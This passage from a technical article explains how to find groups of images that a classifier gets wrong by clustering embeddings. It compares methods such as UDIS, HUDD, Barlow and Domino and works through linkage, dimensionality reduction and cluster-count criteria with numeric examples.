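where D measures how much the predicted class probabilities change when someone sets the concept to absent or present by hand. It then keeps the concepts with the highest average score among the mistakes in each class. This selection improved the results in the researchers' own tests, but the score can miss a concept about which the network is confidently wrong. If the network is 99% sure that a small bird is medium-sized, setting "medium size" to present changes almost nothing, and the change from setting it to absent counts for only 1%.

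When the method works, each cluster comes with a description based on named attributes that the network used. One group contained landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, largely because the network had wrongly predicted "medium size". But the approach brings back the problem of listing attributes in advance, since an unlisted cause can't be one of the logits. It also requires a concept bottleneck model. If the developer trains one just for the analysis, the clusters describe that model's mistakes, which may differ from those of the original classifier.

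### The model's own representation or an outside one?

Konforti and colleagues object to outside encoders because their explanations are not directly connected to how the classifier reached its answer. For one group of misclassified women in CelebA, one method that used an outside model gave the keyword "native", and another gave "man". Wang and colleagues add that an encoder may work poorly on kinds of data far from its training data.

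These are good objections to explaining errors with an outside encoder, but they are weaker when the encoder is only used to find errors. If the classifier mislabels 60 of the 100 night photographs in a cluster, that cluster is an error subgroup regardless of which network produced the embeddings. The classifier's own representation becomes more important when the developer wants to know whether darkness itself caused the mistakes.

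A person has to look at each cluster and recognise what its images share. An outside encoder can help because a general-purpose network records many visible properties that the classifier may have discarded. Attaoui and colleagues found that outside encoders without further training gave purer clusters than relevance maps did, but most of the causes of failure they added, such as masks, darkness and blur, were easy to see. CLIP's embedding might barely register a faint pattern left by one hospital's scanner, even if that pattern is prominent in the classifier's embedding.

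An outside encoder therefore seems the better first choice when the suspected causes of failure are visible conditions, and the classifier's penultimate layer when the suspected cause is a cue that people would overlook. Using both adds little computation, since each requires only one pass over the test images.

### Reducing the number of dimensions

Many methods shorten the embeddings before clustering them, because with thousands of numbers per image, the distances between images can become nearly equal, which makes groups hard to find. UDIS and HUDD skip this step.

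Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on, and keeps the first few. It can't push images further apart, because dropping directions only shortens distances. It can erase a cluster, though, and small ones are most at risk. If a share p of the images lies at a distance d from the rest along some direction, the gap adds

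p(1 − p) × d²

to the variance in that direction. Two equal halves add 0.25 d², while a group of 2% adds 0.0196 d², about a thirteenth as much. PCA may therefore drop the direction that separates a small error subgroup and keep one that separates, say, indoor from outdoor pictures.

The number of directions needed depends on how varied the images are. In Alblas and colleagues' data, capturing 90% of the variance took about 30 directions for the three military videos and 140 for the dogs. Attaoui and colleagues kept ten directions.

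UMAP, a more flexible method, links each image to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones, and then arranges the images in a few dimensions so that linked images stay together. It sets the scale separately around each image, using the distance to that image's n-th neighbour. As a result, dense and sparse regions look similar, and the gaps between clusters only weakly reflect the original distances.

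Reducing the embeddings' dimensions with UMAP before clustering often helps the clustering algorithm. In Attaoui and colleagues' comparison, pipelines that used outside encoders without further training captured a median of 85% of the known causes of failure with UMAP, against 55% with PCA or no reduction. However, UMAP can also produce clusters that aren't in the original data, which *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes as a known problem when users choose its settings badly.

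The mathematics is clearest for t-SNE, an older method in the same family. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that t-SNE's output doesn't change if the same constant is added to every squared distance. The method weights a neighbour at distance d by exp(−d² / 2σ²) and divides by the sum of all such weights, so the constant cancels.

Suppose images in the same cluster are at distance 1 and images in different clusters are at distance 3. The squared distances are 1 and 9, and the silhouette score is (3 − 1) / 3, or 0.67. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance gives distances of 31.64 and 31.76 and a silhouette score of 0.004. The clusters have practically vanished, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot. Bergam and colleagues also prove the reverse, that two sets of images whose distances differ by less than 1% can give completely different plots.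 In one of their experiments, adding one point to data with two real clusters made the clusters disappear from the plot.

These proofs are about t-SNE, but UMAP has a similar weakness because it measures each image's distances relative to its nearest neighbour. The classifier's accuracy on a false cluster can still be computed correctly, since the images' labels and predictions haven't changed. But the images in the cluster may have nothing in common, or one real group may be split among several clusters.

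*CASPER* (2026) describes another way to shorten the embedding. The method adds a small layer after the penultimate one and trains it in the same way as the original classifier, so that the shorter embedding keeps whatever matters for the predictions. This avoids UMAP's distortions, but the new layer may discard attributes that don't help with classification, just as the penultimate layer can.

The safest way to build a cluster tree is to compute distances from the full embedding and use UMAP only to display the result. A developer who clusters the reduced embeddings can repeat the reduction with different settings and check whether the images in each low-accuracy cluster are also close together in the full embedding.

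## Building the tree of clusters and reading accuracy from it

Bottom-up clustering, also called agglomerative, builds a tree by starting with single images and merging them, while top-down clustering starts with the whole set and splits it. UDIS and HUDD work from the bottom up. InfEmbed-Rule, a tree-like method by Wang and colleagues, works from the top down.

### Merging images with Ward linkage

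Each merge reduces the number of clusters by one, so n images take n − 1 merges. The linkage is the rule that decides which two clusters to merge next. UDIS uses Ward linkage, which merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance of images from their cluster means. For clusters A and B, containing |A| and |B| images, this addition is

cost = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × (distance between the two means)².

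For two single images, the cost is half their squared distance.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each embedding is one number instead of 2,048, and six images have the embeddings 0, 1, 3, 4, 8 and 15.

| Step | Merge | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 × 1² = 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 1/2 × 1² = 0.5 |
| 3 | {0, 1} and {3, 4} | 4/4 × 3² = 9 |
| 4 | 8 and 15 | 1/2 × 7² = 24.5 |
| 5 | {0, 1, 3, 4} and {8, 15} | 8/6 × 9.5² = 120.3 |

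The fourth merge joins the images at 8 and 15, which are 7 apart, even though the image at 8 is only 6 from the mean of the first four. The size factor is 1/2 for joining two single images and 4/5 for adding an image to a cluster of four, so the first option increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 24.5 and the second by 28.8. Ward linkage penalizes adding a distant image to a large cluster, so unusual images can end up together because neither fits anywhere else. If the classifier got both images wrong, the tree would contain a cluster with an accuracy of 0%, although the two mistakes might be unrelated.

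The five merges add a total of 154.8 to the squared distance within clusters, which equals the total squared distance of the six numbers from their overall mean. The last merge accounts for 78% of that, which suggests that the top split of the tree separates quite different images.

After a merge, the program doesn't have to go back to the embeddings. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, give a formula for updating the costs. When clusters i and j merge, the cost of joining the result to another cluster k is

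D(i∪j, k) = [(nᵢ + nₖ) D(i, k) + (nⱼ + nₖ) D(j, k) − nₖ D(i, j)] / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ),

where each n is the number of images in a cluster. For {3, 4} and 8, this gives (2 × 12.5 + 2 × 8 − 0.5) / 3 = 13.5, the same as the direct calculation.

Murtagh and Legendre also warn that programs implement Ward linkage differently. Some require squared distances as input and others square the distances themselves, so supplying the wrong kind can produce a very different tree. Programs also differ in the height they give a merge. The images at 8 and 15 merge at height 49 in one version and 7 in the other. Both versions build the same tree, but a cut at height 10 would separate the images in the first and keep them together in the second.

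At each step, Ward linkage makes the merge that least increases the total variance within clusters, and it never undoes a merge. This doesn't guarantee the best clusters later on, but finding the best ones with certainty would take impractically long on a large set of images.

### Other linkages

Single linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their closest pair of images, one from each cluster. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all such pairs, and complete linkage, which *Clustering* (2022) also describes, uses the farthest pair. On the six numbers above, all four linkages give the same first three merges and then give different results for the image at 8.

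| Linkage | From 8 to {0, 1, 3, 4} | From 8 to 15 | 8 joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 4 | 7 | the four |
| Average | 6 | 7 | the four |
| Complete | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Ward (cost) | 28.8 | 24.5 | 15 |

The choice of linkage changes the accuracies. If the classifier got only images 8 and 15 wrong, the top split of the Ward tree gives clusters with accuracies of 100% and 0%. Single and average linkage give 80% and 0%, with only one image in the second cluster.

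Single linkage is prone to chaining because one close pair is enough to join two clusters. In a set of street photographs taken around the clock, noon pictures resemble afternoon pictures, which resemble dusk pictures, which resemble night pictures. Single linkage can join them all before the night pictures form their own cluster. The average accuracy of the merged cluster would then hide low accuracy on night pictures.

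Average linkage is less prone to chaining, but it often leaves unusual images in tiny clusters, whose accuracy is hard to judge. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) used it to cluster X-rays by profiles of their fine and coarse detail, then combined all clusters of fewer than 10 images into one outlier group. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the classifier's AUC on images from one hospital was 0.74 overall but 0.53 in the outlier group, barely better than guessing. In a Spanish collection, the outliers had a slightly higher AUC than the rest. The low AUC is a useful warning about unusual X-rays, but the outlier group is not an error subgroup in the sense used here, because its images have only their distance from the other images in common.

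Ward linkage seems a reasonable default for finding error subgroups because its size factor favours merging small clusters, which leaves fewer images on their own. Some clusters may be collections of leftover images, but a developer can notice this by looking at them.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Bottom-up clustering normally starts from the distances between all pairs of images. For n images there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 49,995,000 for 10,000 images. At eight bytes each, the distances take up 400 megabytes. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images have 1.25 billion pairs, whose distances take up 10 gigabytes.

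A simple program that searches the whole table before every merge takes time proportional to n³ for n images. For the four linkages above, a better algorithm reduces this to n², according to *Hierarchical Agglomerative Graph Clustering in Nearly-Linear Time* (2021). Doubling the number of images then multiplies the time by four instead of eight. Another shortcut for single linkage is to find the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the images, which *Bayesian Hierarchical Clustering with Exponential Family* (2015) explains is equivalent to building the cluster tree.

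These computing requirements are manageable for most test sets, but with millions of images a developer may have to cluster a sample, which makes rare error subgroups harder to find.

### Splitting from the top down

Top-down clustering doesn't need every pair. InfEmbed-Rule runs k-means on the whole test set with a small number of clusters, then runs it again within each cluster, and so on. It stops when a cluster is large and inaccurate enough to report, or too small to split. Wang and colleagues call the number of clusters per split the branching factor. Accuracy determines which clusters the method keeps splitting, while k-means alone determines how it divides them. (Influence embeddings already contain information about the errors, so the divisions still depend on them indirectly.)

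Splitting 10,000 images in two takes 20,000 distances per round of k-means, while comparing all pairs takes 50 million. Fahmy and colleagues argued that bottom-up clustering is faster, but they relied on the worst-case running time of k-means, which is misleading in practice. Their largest set had 5,371 misclassified images, or 14.4 million pairs, while a round of k-means with 20 clusters needs about 107,000 distances. Wang and colleagues found the clustering step almost instantaneous. Fahmy and colleagues also gave a better reason, which is that a single bottom-up run gives every possible number of clusters, whereas ordinary k-means has to run again for each.

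Merging from the bottom up and splitting from the top down can produce different trees from the same embeddings. Suppose four images have one-dimensional embeddings at 0, 3, 5 and 8. Ward linkage first merges 3 and 5, which raises the total squared distance from the cluster means by 2. It then adds either 0 or 8 to that pair, giving two clusters such as {0, 3, 5} and {8}, with a total of 12.7. A top-down split into {0, 3} and {5, 8} has a total of only 9. Ward linkage can't reach this split because it would have to undo its first merge.

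K-means can also miss the better split. Starting from centres at 0 and 8, it finds the better split, {0, 3} and {5, 8}. Starting from centres at 5 and 8, it assigns the first three images to the centre at 5 and moves that centre to 2.7. It then stops because each image is already assigned to its nearest centre. Programs usually run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the smallest total.

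Bottom-up clustering seems safer than top-down splitting for finding small error subgroups. A top-down split is based on all the images at once, so it is likely to find a broad division such as day and night. But it may divide a group of 30 similar photographs, because they contribute little to the total distance. Bottom-up clustering is likely to merge those 30 early and keep them as one cluster in the tree.

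A top-down method can also use errors to choose which cluster to split next. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, did this with records of Dutch students, looking for groups that an algorithm had flagged unusually often as likely to be misusing a grant. Their method splits the cluster in which the measure of interest varies most, normally by k-means or a version of it for categories. For right and wrong answers, the standard deviation in a cluster with accuracy a is

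√[a(1 − a)],

which is 0.5 at an accuracy of 50% and 0.22 at 95%. Applied to an image classifier, the method would first split clusters that are about half wrong. A small failing group inside a large, accurate cluster would have to wait its turn.

### One child above, one child below

The UDIS tree uses Euclidean distance, and each cluster of two or more images has two children, the clusters that merged to form it. To calculate every cluster's accuracy, a program records 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each mistake, adds the children's totals at each merge, and divides each cluster's total by its number of images. For 19,962 faces, the size of CelebA's test set, the tree has 39,923 clusters, including those with a single image.

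Reading the tree from the top, Krishnakumar and colleagues noticed that each split produced one cluster of relatively high accuracy and one of relatively low accuracy. This pattern is partly arithmetic, so it does not by itself show that the embedding separates easy images from hard ones. The parent's accuracy is the average of its children's accuracies, weighted by size, so whenever the children's accuracies differ, one is above the parent's and the other is below it. Even a random split usually has this result. If 200 images containing 20 mistakes are split at random into groups of 150 and 50, the two accuracies are equal only when exactly 5 mistakes land in the smaller group, which happens about one time in five.

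The effect is stronger further down the tree. A cluster of two images, one classified correctly and one misclassified, must split into children with accuracies of 100% and 0%. The only clusters that can never show the pattern are those whose images are all classified correctly or all misclassified, because their children must have equal accuracies.

The same arithmetic makes one check in Holstege and colleagues' method redundant. The method accepts a split only if at least one child's average equals or exceeds the parent's. This is always true, so only the minimum cluster size can cause the method to reject a split.

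### How large a gap is surprising

The useful evidence is the size of the gap. Suppose a cluster of 200 images splits as follows:

| | Images | Mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 200 | 20 | 90% |
| Larger child | 150 | 6 | 96% |
| Smaller child | 50 | 14 | 72% |

The gap is 24 points. In random splits into groups of these sizes, the gap would average zero, with a typical fluctuation (the standard error) of

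√[a(1 − a)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)] = √[0.9 × 0.1 × (1/150 + 1/50)] ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. The observed gap is nearly five times as large. A random group of 50 would contain 14 or more of the 20 mistakes roughly once in 100,000 tries, so the embedding has almost certainly picked up something related to the errors. This calculation is for a single split chosen in advance. A developer who searches a whole tree for the largest gap needs stronger evidence, which a later section discusses.

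The same accuracy gap means much less in a small cluster. If a cluster of 20 images, two of them misclassified, is split at random into groups of 15 and 5, both mistakes land in the smaller group about 5% of the time. The accuracies are then 100% and 60%, a gap of 40 points.

The smaller child also tends to look more extreme. If the children's accuracies differ by g, the larger child's accuracy differs from the parent's by g × n₂/(n₁ + n₂), and the smaller child's by g × n₁/(n₁ + n₂). In the example, these differences are 6 and 18 points. A list ranked by accuracy will therefore tend to have small clusters at both ends, even if the clustering is unrelated to the errors.

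Comparing the clusters to random groups is a direct way to check for this. Halimi and colleagues did so with 1,698 to 2,978 chest X-rays for each of three conditions. They divided the images into 2 to 10 clusters and measured how much the classifier's AUC varied among them. They then assigned the images to random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of healthy and diseased cases, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. The AUC always varied more among the real clusters, sometimes nearly twice as much.

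This is good evidence that the clusters contained real information about performance. But chance also produces a lot of variation. Even in the best cases, random groups varied at least half as much as the real ones. The result also depended on the distance measure. Euclidean distance did only slightly better than random groups, while a measure that compared the shapes of the profiles and ignored their overall level did best. Halimi and colleagues clustered frequency profiles with k-medoids, a relative of k-means, for this test, so the numbers don't carry over to UDIS. The same comparison would be easy to run on a UDIS tree by shuffling the record of right and wrong answers among the images, recomputing the gaps, and counting how often they are as large as the real ones.

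### Why embeddings can do better than chance

Because the penultimate-layer embedding determines the classifier's scores, two images with almost the same embedding usually get the same prediction. Predictions are usually right in parts of the embedding space where one class scores far above the rest, and mistakes are common where two classes are nearly tied for the top score. A tree that separates these regions will show larger gaps in accuracy between clusters than random splits do.

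Such a gap can be real even if the cluster is not an error subgroup. For example, a cluster of faces on which "smiling" and "not smiling" are nearly tied might contain half-smiles, blurred photographs and people partly hidden by a hand, with no common cause of error.

Clustering is more promising for finding errors caused by spurious correlations, because a network that relies on the background must encode it in the embedding. Images of waterbirds on land can then form their own cluster, in which the errors share a cause.

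In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) found some support for this explanation. They built test cases in which a classifier did badly on a known group of images, then compared embeddings using the same grouping method. They scored each group the method found by the share of its ten most strongly assigned images that belonged to the known group. With trained classifiers and ordinary photographs, CLIP's embeddings scored nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own. The difference was much smaller when the classifier failed on the group because of a spurious correlation. On medical images, the classifier's embeddings were competitive when the cause was a spurious correlation and worst when the group was rare or had many wrong labels.

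Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, suggest another weakness of the classifier's own embedding, which is that a network can memorise its training images, including the few that contradict a spurious correlation. If a network learns to classify faces as old or young from data with few older women, it may give those women embeddings unlike those of older women in the test set. A tree built from both training and test images could then put the two sets of women in different branches, which is a good reason to build the tree from test images alone.

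### Using the mistakes to form the groups

Ward linkage does not use the classifier's mistakes, so its splits may not fall where accuracy changes. In the earlier street example, the low-sun photographs were hidden among photographs of wide roads. A method that uses the classifier's mistakes can search for whatever distinguishes the misclassified images.

#### Barlow's decision tree

Barlow, by Singla and colleagues, builds a decision tree, which splits images by whether a single feature is above or below a threshold. The features come from the penultimate layer of a robust network, one trained to give the same answer when someone makes small deliberate changes to an image. Such features are easier for people to interpret. For the images with one label, or one predicted class, Barlow keeps the 20 features most informative about whether the classifier fails. It then chooses the thresholds that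 best separate mistakes from correct answers. Each image passes through at most three splits.

The earlier purse example came from a one-question Barlow tree, which split the images on a feature that appears to represent buckles. The published figures imply that 47% of the images fell below the threshold, where the error rate was 41.8%, and that the error rate for the rest was 21.0%. If about 1,300 purses were split at random, the difference between the two groups' error rates would have a standard error of 2.6 points, so the actual gap of 20.8 points is about eight standard errors.

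Barlow's groups have short definitions that can also be applied to new images, which don't need labels if Barlow groups by prediction. The disadvantage is that searching many features can produce gaps by chance. Among 2,048 features unrelated to the mistakes, about 93 would show a gap of more than two standard errors, and Barlow picks the most promising ones. This selection could explain a gap of three standard errors, but the purse result is far too large for that. Holstege and colleagues recommend testing groups on separate data for this reason.

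Barlow's quality score also rises partly by arithmetic. The score is the average error rate of the final groups, weighted by each group's share of the mistakes, minus the overall error rate. With error rates eᵢ, shares of the images wᵢ and an overall error rate e, this equals

Σ wᵢ(eᵢ − e)² / e,

which is never negative and can't fall when a group splits further. Singla and colleagues found that deeper trees scored significantly better. Some of that improvement would occur with random splits. They also analysed ImageNet's training images, because there are about 1,300 per class instead of 50. The larger number reduces the role of chance, but the classifier had already seen those images, so its mistakes on them may differ from its mistakes on new ones.

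#### Domino's mixture model

Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues' own method, assumes that every image comes from one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own typical embeddings, mix of true labels and mix of predictions. Domino adjusts the groups to make the observed images as probable as possible, using for each image and group the product

P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ.

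The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions matter relative to the embedding. At γ = 0, Domino groups images by embedding similarity alone. Suppose an image's embedding and prediction fit two groups equally well, but its label makes up 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. At γ = 1, the odds favour the first group by 9 to 1. At γ = 10, they favour it by 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, and only an enormous difference in how well the embedding fits each group could outweigh the label.

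With CLIP or similar embeddings, Domino found the known group in 36% of 1,235 test cases, which included medical images and brain recordings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For ordinary photographs, it did especially well on groups that were rare or had noisy labels. But when the cause was a spurious correlation, the much simpler method of sorting images by true and predicted label, without any embedding, did better. For example, a network that recognises a collapsed lung by the presence of a chest drain mostly misses patients without a drain, so a list of missed cases is already close to the right group.

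Wang and colleagues object that γ is hard to tune. CB-SLICE has the same problem because Konforti and colleagues also use a weight to balance similarity against shared patterns of error. A setting that works on one dataset may produce mixed groups on another, or little more than a sorted list of mistakes.

A more basic problem is that Domino uses an image's true label to help decide which group it joins. If a group consists of smiling faces that the network classified as "not smiling", its accuracy is 0% by definition. Its accuracy will also be 0% on held-out images, even if the mistakes are random, because Domino uses the labels of those images to assign them to groups. So low accuracy in a Domino group is weak evidence of an error subgroup until the developer has checked all the images that fit the group's description.

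#### A direction of failure

Jain and colleagues use the mistakes to find a direction in CLIP's embedding space instead of a set of clusters. For each class, they take held-out images and fit a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that best separates the images the classifier got right from those it got wrong. An image with embedding z then has the score

w · z + b,

where w is the direction at right angles to the boundary and b is a constant. The lower the score, the more the image resembles the classifier's mistakes.

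They tested this on faces from CelebA after strengthening the link between age and gender in the training data, so that most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images the method flagged as likely mistakes. The method picked out these groups more consistently than the classifier's confidence or Domino did.

Once the boundary is fitted, an image's score depends on its embedding and not on whether the classifier got it right. This avoids Domino's problem with held-out images. It also provides a test of whether the mistakes are random, because if they are, the boundary will do no better than chance on images not used to fit it. Jain and colleagues found that the boundary's accuracy on such images rose with the strength of the correlation they had added.

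The method is limited to one direction per class. If a classifier fails on both very dark and overexposed photographs of cats, the mistakes lie on opposite sides of the correct answers, so no flat boundary can separate the mistakes from the correct answers. A cluster tree could put the dark and overexposed photographs in separate clusters, each with low accuracy.

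## Choosing the number of clusters and when to stop splitting

A cluster tree does not determine how many clusters to report. A developer can stop merging after any step, so 19,962 faces can form any number of clusters from 19,962 down to one. If the clusters are too large, a group the classifier often gets wrong is hidden among images it classifies accurately, as the low-sun photographs were in the earlier street example. Clusters that are too small spread errors with the same cause over many clusters. UDIS and HUDD choose the number mainly from the distances between images, UDIS by silhouette score and HUDD by the "knee" of a curve. InfEmbed-Rule instead stops splitting a cluster once the classifier's accuracy on it is low enough to report.

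### The silhouette score and the UDIS cut

For one image, let μ_intra be its mean distance to the other images in its cluster, and μ_near its mean distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette score is

s = (μ_near − μ_intra) / max(μ_near, μ_intra).

An image that is on average 2 away from its own cluster and 8 away from the next one scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. An image that lies closer to another cluster than to its own gets a negative score. The score of a cut is the mean over all images, and Krishnakumar and colleagues look for the cut with the highest score. Their full procedure is:

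1. Keep all-correct branches whole. If the classifier got every image in a branch right, the branch counts as one cluster, however far it could be divided.
2. Limit the sizes. The smallest cluster must have at least 5 images and the largest at most 100, so that a person can look through them.
3. Find the cut with the highest silhouette score by binary search.
4. Drop every cluster whose accuracy is more than two-thirds of the overall accuracy.
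5. Sort the remaining clusters by accuracy, lowest first.

The limits on cluster size largely determine the number of clusters. If no cluster may exceed 100 images, CelebA's 19,962 test faces need at least 200 clusters, even if the silhouette score is highest for two. The 180 blond men in that test set could not all be in one cluster. Sometimes no cut meets both the minimum and maximum size, because 150 nearly identical photographs can merge long before three unusual ones join any cluster.

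The accuracy filter depends on how good the classifier is. For the smile detector, which was 92% accurate, the cut-off is 61.3%. Krishnakumar and colleagues noticed that in two-class problems the clusters below 50% reflected systematic errors, and they set the looser limit to include less obvious cases. In terms of error rates, though, the limit is much stricter for accurate classifiers:

| Overall accuracy | Cut-off | Error rate at the cut-off | Multiple of the overall error rate |
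|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 46% | 54% | 1.7 |
| 92% | 61.3% | 38.7% | 4.8 |
| 99% | 66% | 34% | 34 |

UDIS would discard a cluster in which a 99% accurate classifier gets one image in five wrong, although that is twenty times the classifier's overall error rate. A threshold on the error rate would suit such classifiers better.

### Does the score have a single peak?

Computing the silhouette score for nearly 20,000 possible cuts takes a long time because each score requires calculating many distances. Binary search needs only about 15 steps. Each step checks whether the score is rising or falling at the middle cut of the remaining range, then discards the half that should not contain the peak.

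This works if the scores rise to a single peak and then fall. Krishnakumar and colleagues say they do, because the clustering is poor at both ends of the tree, where all images form one cluster or each image is its own cluster. But low scores at the ends don't rule out several peaks in between. These can occur if the images form groups within groups, such as indoor and outdoor scenes that divide further into kitchens, bedrooms, streets and beaches.

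A small example has two peaks. Suppose 160 images have one-number embeddings in eight tight clumps of 20, at 0, 1, 2.5, 3.5, 100, 101, 102.5 and 103.5. Ward linkage first joins neighbouring clumps into pairs, then joins the pairs on each side, and finally joins the two sides. The silhouette scores are:

| Clusters | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 or 0.89 | 0.93 | nearly 1 |

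With two clusters, an image is about 1.5 from the others on its side and about 100 from those on the other side, so the score is high. With four, an image at 1 is on average 0.5 from the others in its cluster and only 2 from those in the next, which gives a score of 0.75. The score for six clusters depends on which of the equally close pairs merge first. With eight, the distances within clusters are almost zero.

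The best cut has eight clusters, but the search can miss it. If the search compares the score at four clusters with the score at three, the score seems to improve as the number of clusters falls, and the search ends at two. If it compares four with five, it moves toward more clusters and finds eight. It is safer to compute the score at, say, a hundred cuts spread over the allowed range, and then search around the best few.

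### A high silhouette score can accompany useless clusters

Even the cut with the highest silhouette score may not produce useful clusters. The score is higher when clusters are compact and well separated, and UDIS doesn't use the classifier's mistakes to choose the cut, apart from its special treatment of branches where every image is classified correctly.

Alblas and colleagues chose their clustering algorithm and settings by silhouette score, but they conclude from their experiments with dogs and military vehicles that the score does not represent how useful the clusters are. The dog clusters scored 0.67, while the vehicle clusters scored 0.83 even though they mostly reproduced the three source videos. The highest score, 0.87, was for artificially distorted dog pictures, where the method found three clusters for five kinds of distortion.

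### The knee point in HUDD

Splitting clusters makes them tighter, but after some point the improvement is small. A common way to choose the number of clusters is to plot the spread within clusters against the number of clusters and look for the bend, called the elbow or knee. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) call it "statistical folklore" that the elbow marks the right number.

HUDD automates this. Fahmy and colleagues want each cluster to contain images misclassified for the same reason, without breaking such a group into fragments. For each cluster Cⱼ they compute the intra-cluster distance ICD(Cⱼ), the average distance over all pairs of images in it. For K clusters containing |C| images in total, the weighted intra-cluster distance is

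WICD = (1/K) × Σⱼ ICD(Cⱼ) × |Cⱼ| / |C|.

The weights give splits of large clusters a greater effect on the sum. Suppose there are 1,000 images, and a split lowers the average distance in a cluster from 4 to 3. If the cluster has 500 images, the weighted sum falls by 0.5. If it has 20, the sum falls by 0.02. Fahmy and colleagues therefore expect the curve to flatten once further splits only divide small clusters into tiny ones. They estimate the slope of the curve at each K and choose the K where the plot of these slopes bends most.

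The trouble is the factor 1/K. Suppose the images form no groups at all, and every pair is the same distance D apart, which is roughly what happens with random points in thousands of dimensions. No way of dividing them makes the clusters any tighter, so the weighted sum stays at D. But the formula still divides it by K:

WICD = D / K.

With D = 100, dividing by the number of clusters K gives 100 for one cluster, 50 for two, 20 for five, 10 for ten and 5 for twenty. The curve falls steeply and then flattens, as it would if there were real groups. Fahmy and colleagues found that the plain ICD curve was too smooth to show a clear elbow, but that the WICD curve showed one. They attribute the elbow to the weighting by cluster size, but dividing by K is enough to produce a bend.

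It is even possible to calculate where the knee would be. The slope of D/K is −D/K². The knee-point method takes the point farthest from a straight line between the first and last points of a curve. If K runs from 1 to M, that point on the plot of slopes is at about

K = ∛(2M).

The next table compares this with HUDD's results, assuming K runs up to the number of misclassified images. For facial landmarks, Fahmy and colleagues ran the clustering separately for seven parts of the face, so the numbers are averages per run.

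| Network's task | Misclassified images | HUDD's clusters | Knee with no groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 17 |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 15 |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 12 |
| Closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 10 |
| Facial landmarks | 222 | 10 | 8 |

The two columns are similar, but the comparison is rough. Starting the curve at two clusters instead of one would raise the last column by more than half, and real embeddings are not all equally far apart. Even so, a formula that gives 10 to 20 clusters for images without any groups can't show that a network has 14 or 20 distinct causes of error. The individual clusters may still be coherent, which a later section discusses.

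The factor also affects which layer of the network HUDD uses, because HUDD selects the layer with the lowest WICD. Suppose one layer gives 10 clusters with a weighted distance of 4, and another gives 20 clusters with a weighted distance of 5. Their WICD values are 0.40 and 0.25, so HUDD selects the second layer even though its clusters are looser. Leaving out the factor would fix this but would also remove much of the bend that the knee method relies on.

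### Comparing with data that has no groups

A better way to test for real groups is to compare the curve with one from artificial data that has none. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, do this with the gap statistic, which works with any clustering algorithm, including hierarchical ones. For k clusters,

Gap(k) = E*[log W_k] − log W_k.

W_k measures the spread within clusters. For each cluster, it takes the sum of the distances between all its members (usually squared), divides by twice the cluster's size, and adds up the results. E* is the average over artificial datasets, for example points scattered evenly over the same range as the real ones. The rule, as *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016) gives it, is to take the smallest k for which

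Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − s(k + 1),

where s(k + 1) is the standard error of the estimate.

If points are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half reduces W to a quarter of its value, so its logarithm falls by 1.39. If the real embeddings form two tight clumps, splitting them might reduce W to a hundredth of its value, so its logarithm would fall by 4.61. The gap would then rise by the difference, 3.22, which favours two clusters. If W for the real data also fell to a quarter, the gap would not change, and the rule would keep one cluster.

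The silhouette score can't determine whether to split a cluster at all, because it needs at least two clusters to compare. In *DiviK*, Mrukwa and Polanska (2020) point out that few measures can compare a split with no split. They use the gap statistic as a stopping rule in a top-down method for biological data, and leave a cluster whole if the statistic suggests that it is homogeneous. The same test would work at each node of a tree of image clusters.

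*Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) illustrates the contrast with HUDD. Its average within-cluster curve for ten artificial datasets without groups had a nearly constant slope, so it had no knee that could be mistaken for evidence of clusters.

*A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) cites earlier reports that the gap statistic tends to find too many clusters and can fail when some clusters are much denser than others. It also argues that taking the logarithm makes the estimate worse. For image embeddings, the main difficulty is probably choosing the artificial data. The numbers in an embedding are correlated, so even embeddings that form no groups look quite different from evenly scattered points, and the gap statistic may indicate clusters that don't exist.

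X-means, which Pelleg and Moore (2000), in *X-Means*, introduced, tests splits without artificial data. It starts from k-means and tries to divide each cluster in two. As Schmidberger, Ware and Hall, in *XMeans*, explain in the documentation for their version, it decides by comparing the BIC of the two arrangements. The BIC (Bayesian information criterion) rewards a good fit and penalises complexity:

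BIC = log-likelihood − (p/2) × log n,

where n is the number of images and p the number of values the model has to estimate. With embeddings of 2,048 numbers, a second centre adds about 2,049 values.

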